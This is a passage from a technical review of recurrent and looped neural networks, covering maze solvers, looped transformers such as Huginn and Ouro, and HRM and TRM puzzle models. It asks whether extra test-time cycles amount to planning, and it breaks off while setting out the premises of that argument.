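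The second remedy is a "progressive" loss, which starts from random intermediate states:

1. Pick a random number n and run the network for n cycles.
2. Treat the resulting state as a fresh starting point and run k more cycles, where k is also random and n + k is at most m, the maximum number of cycles in training.
3. Compare the answer with the correct one, and adjust the weights only for their effect on the last k cycles.

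The full training loss combines this with an ordinary run of m cycles from the beginning:

loss = (1 − α) · (error after m cycles) + α · (error after n + k cycles)

The network has no information about how many cycles came before, so it can't learn a step that applies only in, say, cycle five. It also trains on correcting its own unfinished or faulty answers.

Networks with both remedies and m = 30 solved 97% of the 512-bit strings after about 200 cycles. Networks with neither solved none. On 59 by 59 mazes, networks with both solved 97%, those with recall alone solved 83%, and every network without recall failed. On 201 by 201 mazes, a network with both solved 74 out of 100 and got a single pixel wrong in 20 of the others.

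Bansal and colleagues also changed the network's state partway through a run. They ran a network on maze B for 50 cycles, then moved its state into a run on maze A. A network with recall dropped the old solution and solved maze A. When they replaced the state with zeros after the network had solved a maze, the network solved it again. The final answer therefore depends on the input maze and very little on the earlier state.

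The DRC has something like both remedies built in, since it receives the board as input in every cycle and carries its state over from move to move. This may be why thinking steps help at first and why its success rate falls only slightly beyond 16 steps.

The remedies are less dependable than the 2022 results suggest. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on 31 by 31 mazes. With the ordinary loss, the network from one training run solved nearly all the larger mazes, while the network from another solved 47.9%. The progressive loss hardly raised the average. It helped more in chess, where accuracy with the ordinary loss fell from 80.8% at cycle 30 to 0.9% at cycle 50, but stayed at 83.5% with the progressive loss.

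Tran and colleagues then tracked individual chess puzzles through the cycles. The network with the ordinary loss reached the right move at some point in 85% of a sample of 512 puzzles, but ended on the right move in none of them. Finding an answer and keeping it are thus separate abilities, and *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) focuses on this distinction.

### Fixed points and path independence

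Bansal and colleagues thought their networks avoided overthinking because the state converged to a fixed point, which further cycles leave unchanged. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a related property. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. They illustrate this with two systems that each hold a single number:

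- x ← x + 1 is path dependent. After n cycles the result is the starting value plus n, so it depends on both the start and the number of cycles.
- x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences approach 1.

For a given problem, a path-independent network moves towards the same final state wherever it starts. An error in an early cycle therefore does no lasting damage, because the faulty state only gives the network a different starting point. A harder problem may take more cycles, and the final state may still be the wrong answer.

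To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on several inputs until it settles, then rerun it on each input, starting from the final state it reached on a different one. The score is the average similarity between each input's old and new final states, with a maximum of 1. On 13 by 13 mazes, a network that scored 0.32 solved 87%, and one that scored 1.00 solved all of them. When started from the most harmful states the researchers could find, the first network solved none of the mazes, while the second still solved them all.

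Path-independence scores and accuracy rose together across many networks, but a third factor could have caused both. To test this, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change the score. Starting half of the examples from random noise, or varying the number of cycles at random, raised both the score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing networks for reaching the same end state from different starts lowered both. This is better evidence that path independence itself improves accuracy, although each change may also have affected training in other ways.

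A correct procedure doesn't have to be path independent. The maze-marking rule never removes a mark, so a stray mark in a walled-off area would stay there. The rule works because it always starts with a single mark at the goal, and extra cycles do no harm because it stops at a fixed point. Path independence also doesn't show planning. Value iteration with a discount γ below 1 is path independent, since each round multiplies the largest difference between any two value maps by at most γ, but so is the simple averaging rule x ← (x + 1)/2, which involves no planning.

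Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, give a condition that guarantees extra cycles cannot change an answer. The margin is the distance the state can move in any direction before the network's answer changes. If the sizes of all the remaining changes to the state add up to less than the margin, the answer is final. For example, if the next change has size 0.1 and each later one is half as large as the one before, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so with a margin of 0.3 the answer can never change. Shrinking changes alone don't guarantee this. Changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so an answer that has held for a thousand cycles could still flip.

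Viakhirev and colleagues trained small networks with 16 cycles and tested them with up to 128. They sorted the trained networks by whether small differences between states shrank from cycle to cycle ("settling"), stayed about the same ("marginal") or grew ("drifting"). Of the 164 networks that had learned their task, 17 were settling, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points with extra cycles. But 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points.

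The training loss included a penalty on how much the state changes in the last training cycle. With this penalty, the team's main design solved 34% of Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training, compared with 3% without it. Adding the penalty to a generic recurrent network raised its accuracy on additions with longer carries from 12% to 88%.

Settling makes extra cycles safe, but a network can settle on a wrong answer. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, the network settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) describes networks whose answers change less and less from cycle to cycle while they become more confidently wrong. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026), however, smaller remaining changes go with fewer errors, so settling can be a useful sign of correctness in a well-trained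 network.

### Mazes that differ in something other than size

All the mazes in the 2021 and 2022 experiments had two things in common. The start was always at a dead end, with one open neighbour, and there were no loops, so only one route led to the goal. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, took the best maze network from each of the two 2022 studies and changed these conditions:

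| Change to the test mazes | Network of Bansal and colleagues | Network of Anil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99 by 99 | Solved all of them with 3,000 cycles | Nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse above 59 by 59 |
| Start may have several open neighbours (9 by 9) | Fell from 100% to 72% | Fell from 100% to 94% |
| Loops added | Fell steeply | Fell steeply |

Running more cycles did not fix either of the last two failures. Both networks could solve mazes with over a hundred times the area of the training mazes, yet they failed on some small mazes because of a change that most people wouldn't notice.

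The network of Bansal and colleagues seems to have learned dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly fills in every square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Side branches shrink back to their junctions until only the route is left, but a loop is never filled in because each of its squares has at least two open neighbours. The network also left loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and the two gave identical outputs in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong.

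Dead-end filling finds the route in a loop-free maze without comparing routes. It doesn't measure length, so when two routes lead to the goal it keeps both. Schwarzschild and colleagues had published pictures of a network that first showed two routes and then narrowed them down to one. Dead-end filling produces similar pictures, because a wrong branch stays open until it has been filled in all the way to the fork, so the pictures alone don't show that the network chose between plans. Two of the four claims about planning are true of dead-end filling, since it refines its answer and ends with a route. It doesn't predict where a route leads or search among alternatives.

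The time the marking rule needs depends on the length of the route, but dead-end filling needs one cycle for each step from the route to the end of the deepest side branch. Larger mazes tend to have both longer routes and deeper branches, so varying only the size of the maze doesn't distinguish the two methods.

Dead-end filling explains only part of the network's behaviour, though. The method works just as well when the start has several open neighbours, but the network often failed on such mazes. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network learned the method only approximately. The network may also have relied on the start being at a dead end, as in every training maze.

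Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on a more varied set of 9 by 9 mazes, a few of which had loops. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks became worse at larger mazes, and their errors no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

The same study also found that a network can solve mazes without reaching a fixed point. The network of Bansal and colleagues usually ended up alternating between two states. It did so on all 100 of the 39 by 39 mazes and still solved every one. The network of Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point but made more mistakes. Anil and colleagues' definition had already allowed for such cycles, since it requires the same long-run behaviour rather than a single final state.

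Later studies have treated loops in mazes as a complication to control for. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) adds a set of loop-free mazes to a standard benchmark because several equally short routes can keep a network from settling on one answer. Convergence is easier to study on these mazes, but they never require a network to choose between routes.

A problem can also become harder without becoming larger. Viakhirev and colleagues tested size and difficulty separately, using the task of finding which points in a graph can be reached from a given point. Networks that had learned the task failed completely on larger graphs. On graphs of the same size with longer paths, the settling networks were right 92% of the time. More cycles allow the extra rounds of computation that longer paths need, but they don't help a network whose layers work only at one graph size.

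Unlike the DRC, which learned from reward, these networks all learned from correct answers. Ghugare and colleagues ran a comparable test with reward-trained agents, which practised on nearby goals and then had to reach distant ones. In one task, similar to Sokoban, most boxes were already in place during training and none were at test. Their recurrent network learned faster than feedforward networks on all five tasks and finished ahead on four, even against networks with up to five times as many parameters. But they trained a separate network for each number of cycles, and performance often peaked at five. The results suggest that repeating layers helps, but they don't show that a trained agent does better when run for more cycles.

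### Measuring how many steps a learned procedure needs

Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, asked how the time a network gets in training affects the procedure it learns. They used the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), a recurrent network that can write to a separate memory and read from it. To find the shortest path in a graph, it works in four phases:

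1. It reads the graph, one link at a time, and stores it in memory.
2. It reads the question, which names two points.
3. It runs for p planning steps, during which its input is all zeros.
4. It outputs the links of the path, one by one.

In phase 3 the network gets no new information and works only with what it has stored. "Planning" is just the name of the phase. Earlier work set p, the number of steps in this phase, to 0 or 10 regardless of the problem. Shamshoum and colleagues compared p = 10 with larger constants and with p = n, which allows one step for every link in the graph.

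In tests on larger graphs, the network's memory filled up. Making the memory five times larger reduced accuracy almost to zero, because the network's lookups then spread over too many cells. The researchers fixed this by sharpening the lookups. Without the fix, this memory fault would have looked like a failure of the learned procedure.

On graphs larger than those in training, the network with p = n did much better than the one with p = 10. Only the network with the largest constant budget came close, and it took four times as much computation to train.

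For each graph size n, Shamshoum and colleagues then measured the accuracy Aₙ(p) of the trained networks for every p from 0 to 300. They defined the number of steps a network needs as

p*(n) = the smallest p at which Aₙ(p) exceeds 90% of its maximum

The network trained with ten steps worked only when p was between about 5 and 15. Extra steps didn't improve its answers and soon ruined them. For the network trained with p = n, accuracy stayed low until p reached a threshold p*(n), then jumped and remained high. This threshold was close to n, even for graphs much larger than those in training. This network apparently finishes its computation and then holds the answer until it has to output it.

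p*(n) reflects the training budget as well as the difficulty of the problem. In a preliminary run with p = n², the network reached its plateau after a nearly constant number of steps, regardless of graph size. Networks trained on the same task can therefore learn procedures with very different running times. This weakens any argument that a network must be searching because it needs more time when there are more alternatives.

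Some networks trained with p = n failed to generalise, depending on the random seed, and these also lacked a plateau. Shamshoum and colleagues continued training such networks with a random number of extra planning steps, which produced a plateau and better accuracy on larger inputs. Adding a fixed number of steps, equal to the average of the random number, made no noticeable difference. The benefit came from making the number of steps before the answer unpredictable, which is probably also why the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues helps.

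### Letting the number of cycles vary

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the network should stop. The obvious automatic rule is to stop when the state no longer changes, but under that rule a network that alternates between two states would never stop. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes the opposite fault in a published Sudoku model, which halts at a state that another cycle would change.

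Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, built a stopping point into the computation. Their method, IREM, trains a network to give every pair of a problem x and a candidate answer y a number E(x, y), called its energy, which should be lowest for the correct answer. The method starts from a random y and improves it step by step:

y ← y − λ · (the gradient of E with respect to y)

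The gradient points in the direction the energy rises fastest, so each cycle moves the answer the opposite way to lower the energy. The method stops when the energy no longer changes. Harder problems can take more cycles, and nobody has to set the number in advance.

The step size λ affects whether the cycles converge. With E = (y − 3)², which is lowest at y = 3, and λ = 0.25, a start at 0 leads to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, approaching 3. With λ = 1, the answer jumps from 0 to 6 and back again. The energy is 9 at both points, so the stopping rule would stop at a wrong answer. Du and colleagues adjust λ at test time so that the energy falls smoothly, and harder problems need smaller steps.

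IREM runs only a few cycles during training, so running it longer at test time could make the answer worse. To prevent this, Du and colleagues store earlier results and use some as starting points, much as the progressive loss does. On shortest paths in graphs larger than those in training, IREM's error was 0.046, against 0.108 for a recurrent network. On harder cases of matrix inversion, IREM's advantage almost disappeared, at 0.208 against 0.212.

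Du and colleagues argue that an energy function is easier to learn than a direct solution because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Their example is 3-SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for many variables so that every condition in a list holds. Checking a choice is quick, but finding one that works is widely believed to take exponential time in the worst case. But the argument covers only how hard it is to score a single answer. Reaching the lowest energy may still take a huge number of steps, and the method can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.

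Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016, a method in which the network learns when to stop. In every cycle an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network halts once these numbers add up to about 1. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it halts after the third cycle and outputs an average of the three cycles' results with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where the last weight is reduced so that the weights add up to 1. A penalty on the number of cycles keeps the network from running as long as possible.

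Bansal and colleagues point out that early studies of this method tested networks only on problems like those in training. A later variant, PonderNet, which treats the halting time as a random variable, did better on problems harder than those in training. Pressure to finish quickly may hurt performance on such problems. When Bansal and colleagues gave later cycles more weight in the loss, as a simple form of time penalty, their networks solved 72% of the 512-bit strings instead of 97%. Networks trained this way solved 94% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 mazes.

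Viakhirev and colleagues warn that spending more cycles on harder problems does not by itself show that a network is deliberating, because the state of almost any recurrent network keeps changing for longer when the input is harder. They treat the extra cycles as evidence of deliberation only if the network also settles on the correct answer.

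## Language models and small puzzle solvers that repeat their layers

Each maze network learned a single task from examples. Language models learn from general text, in which some words take hardly any computation to predict and others depend on several steps of reasoning. Extra cycles help these models too, but it is harder to tell what the cycles do because there is no single procedure to compare them with.

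### How a looped transformer works

An ordinary transformer keeps a hidden state for every token of the text. Each layer updates all these states, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and each layer has its own parameters. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times. In a common design, it predicts the next token as follows:

1. A few opening layers, used once, turn each token into a list of numbers e.
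2. A shared block of layers computes a new hidden state from e and the old state, s(n+1) = R(e, s(n)). The state starts as random noise, and the block runs r times.
3. A few closing layers, used once, turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

The model repeats this for each token it writes, so it combines internal cycles with reading a sequence.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers. With r = 32, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers took two features from the work on mazes: the block reads the input in every cycle, and the random starting state encourages path independence.

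They also drew r at random during training. It averaged 32 and was usually lower, but occasionally much higher, so the model could not rely on a fixed schedule. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight cycles.

A model built with a loop may not learn to use it. In Geiping and colleagues' first attempt, the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical and training stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous cycle, so it predicted text equally well with one cycle and with 32. The third attempt succeeded after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their numbers and lowered the learning rate.

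### Accuracy by task and number of cycles

The finished Huginn model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. It solved none of them with one cycle and 42% with 32 cycles under lenient scoring. It needed fewer cycles on other tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it came close to its best score with eight cycles. On science questions that mainly test recall, it scored 84.8% with four cycles, 93.6% with 16 and 93.5% with 32.

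The number of useful cycles also depended on the prompt. On a set of harder science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 cycles when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A model may therefore need more cycles for the same question because it has more text to take in.

As a control, Geiping and colleagues trained a model with the same number of parameters and the same data that ran the shared block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the control solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model about 10%. The looped model did far more computation in training, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is the best use of that computation.

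The researchers also let the model stop whenever another cycle barely changed its prediction. It ran for about 3.5 more cycles on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, the opposite of what one would expect if the number of cycles measured steps of deduction.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro family of language models on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model repeats its entire stack of layers, 24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter one. The researchers began training with eight cycles but cut them to four because training became unstable. They trained the models to predict the next token after every cycle, and trained a gate to determine when to stop. They then tested the models with fixed numbers of cycles, up to twice as many as in most of their training. The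 table shows results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems. The "Thinking" models had further training in writing long chains of thought.

| Cycles | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
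| 4 (as in training) | 67.5% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

The second cycle brings most of the gain, and accuracy peaks at or near the number of cycles used in training. With more cycles than that, the exam score falls slowly, but the larger Thinking model loses almost half its accuracy. Long written solutions probably increase the loss, because errors compound over thousands of tokens.

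Huginn shows no such sharp drop in accuracy past 32 cycles, its average in training. A version with averaged weights solved 47% of the GSM8K problems with 64 cycles. This is likely because Huginn trained with a random number of cycles, while Ouro used a fixed number within each stage of training. But the two models also differ in many other ways.

### What a repeated pass is worth

A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but it also does more computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made the comparison at equal compute. All their models had an effective depth of 20 layers. An ordinary model used 20 different layers, while the looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block that filled the remaining 16 places by running two, four or eight times. From 116 training runs, the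 researchers fitted the formula

loss = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. N₁ is the number of parameters used once, N₂ the number in the shared block, and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the shared block helps. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

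The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, and eight passes to about 2.6. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and r = 4 predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

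The exponent φ also depends on how researchers train and build the loop. Tracing errors back through only the last few cycles, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered φ to 0.38. This is a milder version of the shortcut that failed for Pang and Werbos. Adding parallel channels that carry information between cycles raised φ to 0.65.

Another design came closer to matching the performance of ordinary models. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) added a gate that mixes the old state with the new one, as in Ghugare and colleagues' network. At equal compute, their smallest model slightly outperformed an ordinary one with almost three times as many parameters. Their medium and large models did slightly worse than ordinary ones when trained on the standard amount of data.

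All these measurements are of how well models predict text on average, which depends heavily on knowing facts, and looping doesn't help a model store facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter.

Looping did help the models combine what they had learned. In one test, they had to work out nested arithmetic expressions, with all results taken modulo 23, without writing any intermediate steps:

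| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 12 different layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The last two models do the same amount of computation, but the one with a quarter as many layers to learn does much better on the longest expressions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes a repeated procedure easier to find, because an ordinary network has to learn the same operation separately at each depth. Ouro's results on standard tests are consistent with this explanation. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, by 78.9% to 72.9%, but lost to it on MMLU, by 67.4% to 73.2%.

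Repeating the layers more times can also make a model much worse. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four 7-billion-parameter programming models on 18 trillion tokens each, with one, two, three and four passes through the layers respectively. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the one-pass model scored 43.0%, the two-pass model 64.4% and the three-pass model 27.6%. The advice to "only loop once" in the paper's subtitle means repeating the layers once, for two passes in total.

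This drop probably reflects the model's design more than looping in general. To run the passes in parallel, the model gives each token the preceding token's state from the previous pass, instead of its own. Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch does about as much harm in every repeat, while the benefit shrinks after the second pass. By the third pass, successive updates partly undo each other. Each model was also trained with its own number of passes, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of giving a trained model extra time.

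### Unstable states and tokens that don't need more cycles

Ouro's decline beyond four cycles may come from how its hidden state changes. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in small transformers that repeated a single layer. They trained these networks to add four-digit numbers in four cycles, then ran them for longer. If the layer rescales only what goes into each update, the state keeps growing with every cycle and accuracy eventually collapses. If it rescales the state after each update, the state stays bounded but settles at values that give wrong answers.

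The researchers then fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B with a loss that penalized small differences between states for growing from one cycle to the next, and varied the number of cycles at random. After eight cycles, accuracy on GSM8K was 8.3% below its peak, compared with 20.5% without the method, and the peak was 4% higher. Instability therefore causes part of the decline.

Another problem is that a fixed number of cycles gives every token the same amount of computation. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model into looped models by further training. In the version that ran all its layers twice, as Ouro does, the second pass improved the prediction for only about a quarter of tokens. It made almost no difference for 52% and made the prediction worse for 22%.

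When You and colleagues allowed longer written answers on competition mathematics, the looped versions gained 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points in accuracy for each doubling of test-time compute, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model. But at equal compute, the looped versions remained less accurate than the ordinary model throughout the range in which they could be compared.

You et al. then trained a small decider to predict whether another cycle would help the current token. During training, they checked each decision by comparing the prediction before and after the next cycle. Models with a decider beat the ordinary model by 2.8 points with at most two cycles and by 3.9 points with at most eight. The eight-cycle model used only 2.4 times as much computation per token as the ordinary one, because most tokens stopped early. Performance that levels off when every token gets the same number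 of cycles can therefore keep rising if the model chooses which tokens get more.

### Two small networks that refine a whole answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters. It contains two small transformers that alternate throughout each round of computation. One updates a low-level state several times, then the other updates a high-level state. At the end of the round, the network produces a complete answer and a score for whether to stop or continue. The next round starts from the final states of the previous one.

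A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a representation y of its current answer and a working state z. With x for the puzzle and f for the network, each cycle consists of two kinds of update:

z ← f(z, y + x), repeated several times

y ← f(y, z)

The first update revises the working state using the puzzle and the current answer, and the second revises the answer. The two updates share parameters. Training for both networks uses deep supervision, which compares the answer after every round with the correct one. This trains them to improve their own imperfect answers, much as the progressive loss did for the maze networks.

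Researchers tested the networks on three kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 for training. Maze-Hard requires finding a shortest route through a 30 by 30 maze. In ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM solved 86.0% of the Sudoku puzzles and 91.6% of the mazes in its tests. Weight sharing seems to matter here too. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that TRM scored 84.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, while a control version without shared weights scored 69.8%.

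The ARC-AGI scores attracted the most attention. HRM scored 41% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, and TRM scored 45% on it and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports 15.8% and 1.3% on the two benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters. But HRM and TRM had trained on the example pairs, which DeepSeek-R1 received only in its prompt.

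### Where the ARC-AGI scores came from

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed or removed one part of HRM at a time and tested it on public tasks, which separated several possible causes of the model's performance.

HRM's two-level structure, in which a slow planner is meant to direct a fast worker, contributed little to its performance. When ARC Prize replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's.

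Models trained with two rounds of refinement scored 13 points higher than models trained with one, and models trained with eight rounds scored twice as high as those trained with one. However, the number of rounds in these runs affected training as well as testing.

To separate the two effects, ARC Prize trained HRM with up to 16 rounds of refinement and tested it with fewer. When tested with one round, it scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Adding more rounds at test made much less difference. Training to refine its answers had mostly taught HRM to produce a good answer in the first round, as it had with Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's language models.

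HRM's score also depended on its training data, which included the example pairs, but not the test grids, from the tasks it was tested on. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. To answer, HRM receives the test grid and a code number for the task, but not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. It can't be used on a task whose number wasn't in its training data.

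Data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids, also improved the score considerably. The original study used 1,000 variants of each task, but 300 worked almost as well, and 30 came within four points of the best result. At test, HRM solves many variants of the same task, converts its answers back to the original form and takes a vote. Using fewer variants in the vote lowered the score only a little if the model had trained with many.

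HRM's score on ARC-AGI therefore came mainly from refinement during training, augmented data and training on the examples of the tested tasks, and less from cycles at test time. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) raised the same question about TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, asking how much of its performance came from the architecture, test-time compute or task-specific information. TRM's reported ARC-AGI scores also rely on voting over augmented variants, so part of its test-time compute goes into repeated attempts at a task rather than longer ones.

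### Extra cycles on Sudoku and mazes

Running more cycles at test time matters more on some other puzzles. Shi and colleagues ran trained TRMs for up to 6,400 steps and chose the final answer in two ways. One method took the answer from the run that the network's own stopping score rated most promising, and the other used a program that checked answers against the puzzle's rules and accepted any correct one. Tapa and Nurikabe in the table are logic puzzles in which the player shades grid squares.

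| Puzzle | Normal run | Long run, network picks the answer | Long run, checker picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6% | 85.1% | 91.6% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

On Sudoku, the long run solved most of the puzzles that the normal run had failed. On mazes, it solved no more than the normal run even with the checker, and without the checker the network changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can therefore improve greatly with extra compute on one puzzle and get worse on another.

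Shi and colleagues found that failed runs often settle on a wrong answer and stay there, even after random disturbances to the state. To fix this, a program writes a tentative entry into the input puzzle, such as a digit in an empty Sudoku square, and restarts the network from the beginning. It tries several entries, ranks the results by how well they agree with the puzzle and with the tentative entries, and explores the best ones further. It can also restate the puzzle in an equivalent form. This raised accuracy to 99.7% on Sudoku and 99.1% on Maze-Hard without a checker.

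The outer program carries out a true search. If the network's own cycles already searched well, the program would have added little on mazes. In a Sudoku test with one trained network, restating the puzzle raised accuracy from 87.9% to 98.8% without any tentative entries. A fully general procedure would solve both forms of a puzzle or neither, so what TRM learned still depends on how the puzzle is presented.

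### Steps of a solution or better guesses

An intermediate cycle could produce a partial result that later cycles need. To compute (a × b) + c, for example, a network might compute a × b in an early cycle and add c in a later one. Alternatively, each cycle might produce a complete answer that is right more often than the previous cycle's.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues for the first reading. It proves that a looped transformer can imitate a written chain of thought, with its cycles acting as "latent thoughts". It reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. On simple reasoning tasks, depth from repeated layers helped 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers. Written reasoning often shows a similar curve, but so do many processes with diminishing returns. The proof, like those of Xu and Sato, also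 doesn't show what a trained network does.

The arithmetic test of Zhu and colleagues is stronger evidence that the network computes in steps, because it is unlikely to get the right value for a 24-operation expression modulo 23 without computing parts of it first. But the number of cycles needn't match the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can determine whether two points in a graph are connected using a number of cycles that grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. It joins known connections, doubling the length it can cover each time. A connection of 20 links takes about five doublings, while the maze-marking rule needs 20 cycles.

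Zhu and colleagues also examined Ouro's internal states as it judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. For 1,000 pairs, the answers after the second and third cycles agreed 55% of the time, while those after the second and fourth agreed only 36% of the time. A probe that read the state at the end of one cycle could not reliably predict the answer after the next. They conclude that each cycle does new computation that can overturn an earlier answer.

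That conclusion is sound, but the new computation is not necessarily a step of reasoning. There are only two possible answers, so 36% agreement means the fourth cycle reversed most of the second cycle's answers. A general shift from favouring "yes" to favouring "no" could produce this. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that they observed the intermediate states but could not manipulate them.

Several results favour the second reading. Ouro, HRM and TRM are all trained to give a complete answer after every cycle or round, which rewards them for having a good guess ready at any time. Ouro scores 60.4% on MMLU after its second cycle, compared with 67.5% after its last. Hegazy and colleagues' model keeps about 92% of its accuracy when it runs half its cycles, though they had trained it to answer after any number of cycles. For most tokens in You and colleagues' Ouro-style model, the second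 pass changed nothing or did harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first pass only does preparatory work for the second.

A network's early answers can be both poor guesses and steps towards a solution. In Sudoku, a complete grid of early guesses may score poorly as a whole but contain a few squares that are certainly right, and each of these narrows the choices for its neighbours in the next cycle.

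Causal interventions could distinguish between the interpretations. In the arithmetic task, researchers could replace the stored value of a × b after an early cycle and see whether the final answer changes by the right amount. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) uses interventions of this general kind on Sudoku and mazes, copying activations from one run of HRM into another. For ARC-AGI, it uses methods that only read the states, because the tasks differ so much that the effects of an intervention would be hard to interpret.

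## Why performance can rise with compute without planning

The argument from extra compute to planning has three premises:

1. A trained network performs better when it computes for longer.
2. Its weights and the information it receives stay the same, so the extra computation must cause the improvement.
3. Planning algorithms also perform better when they compute for longer.

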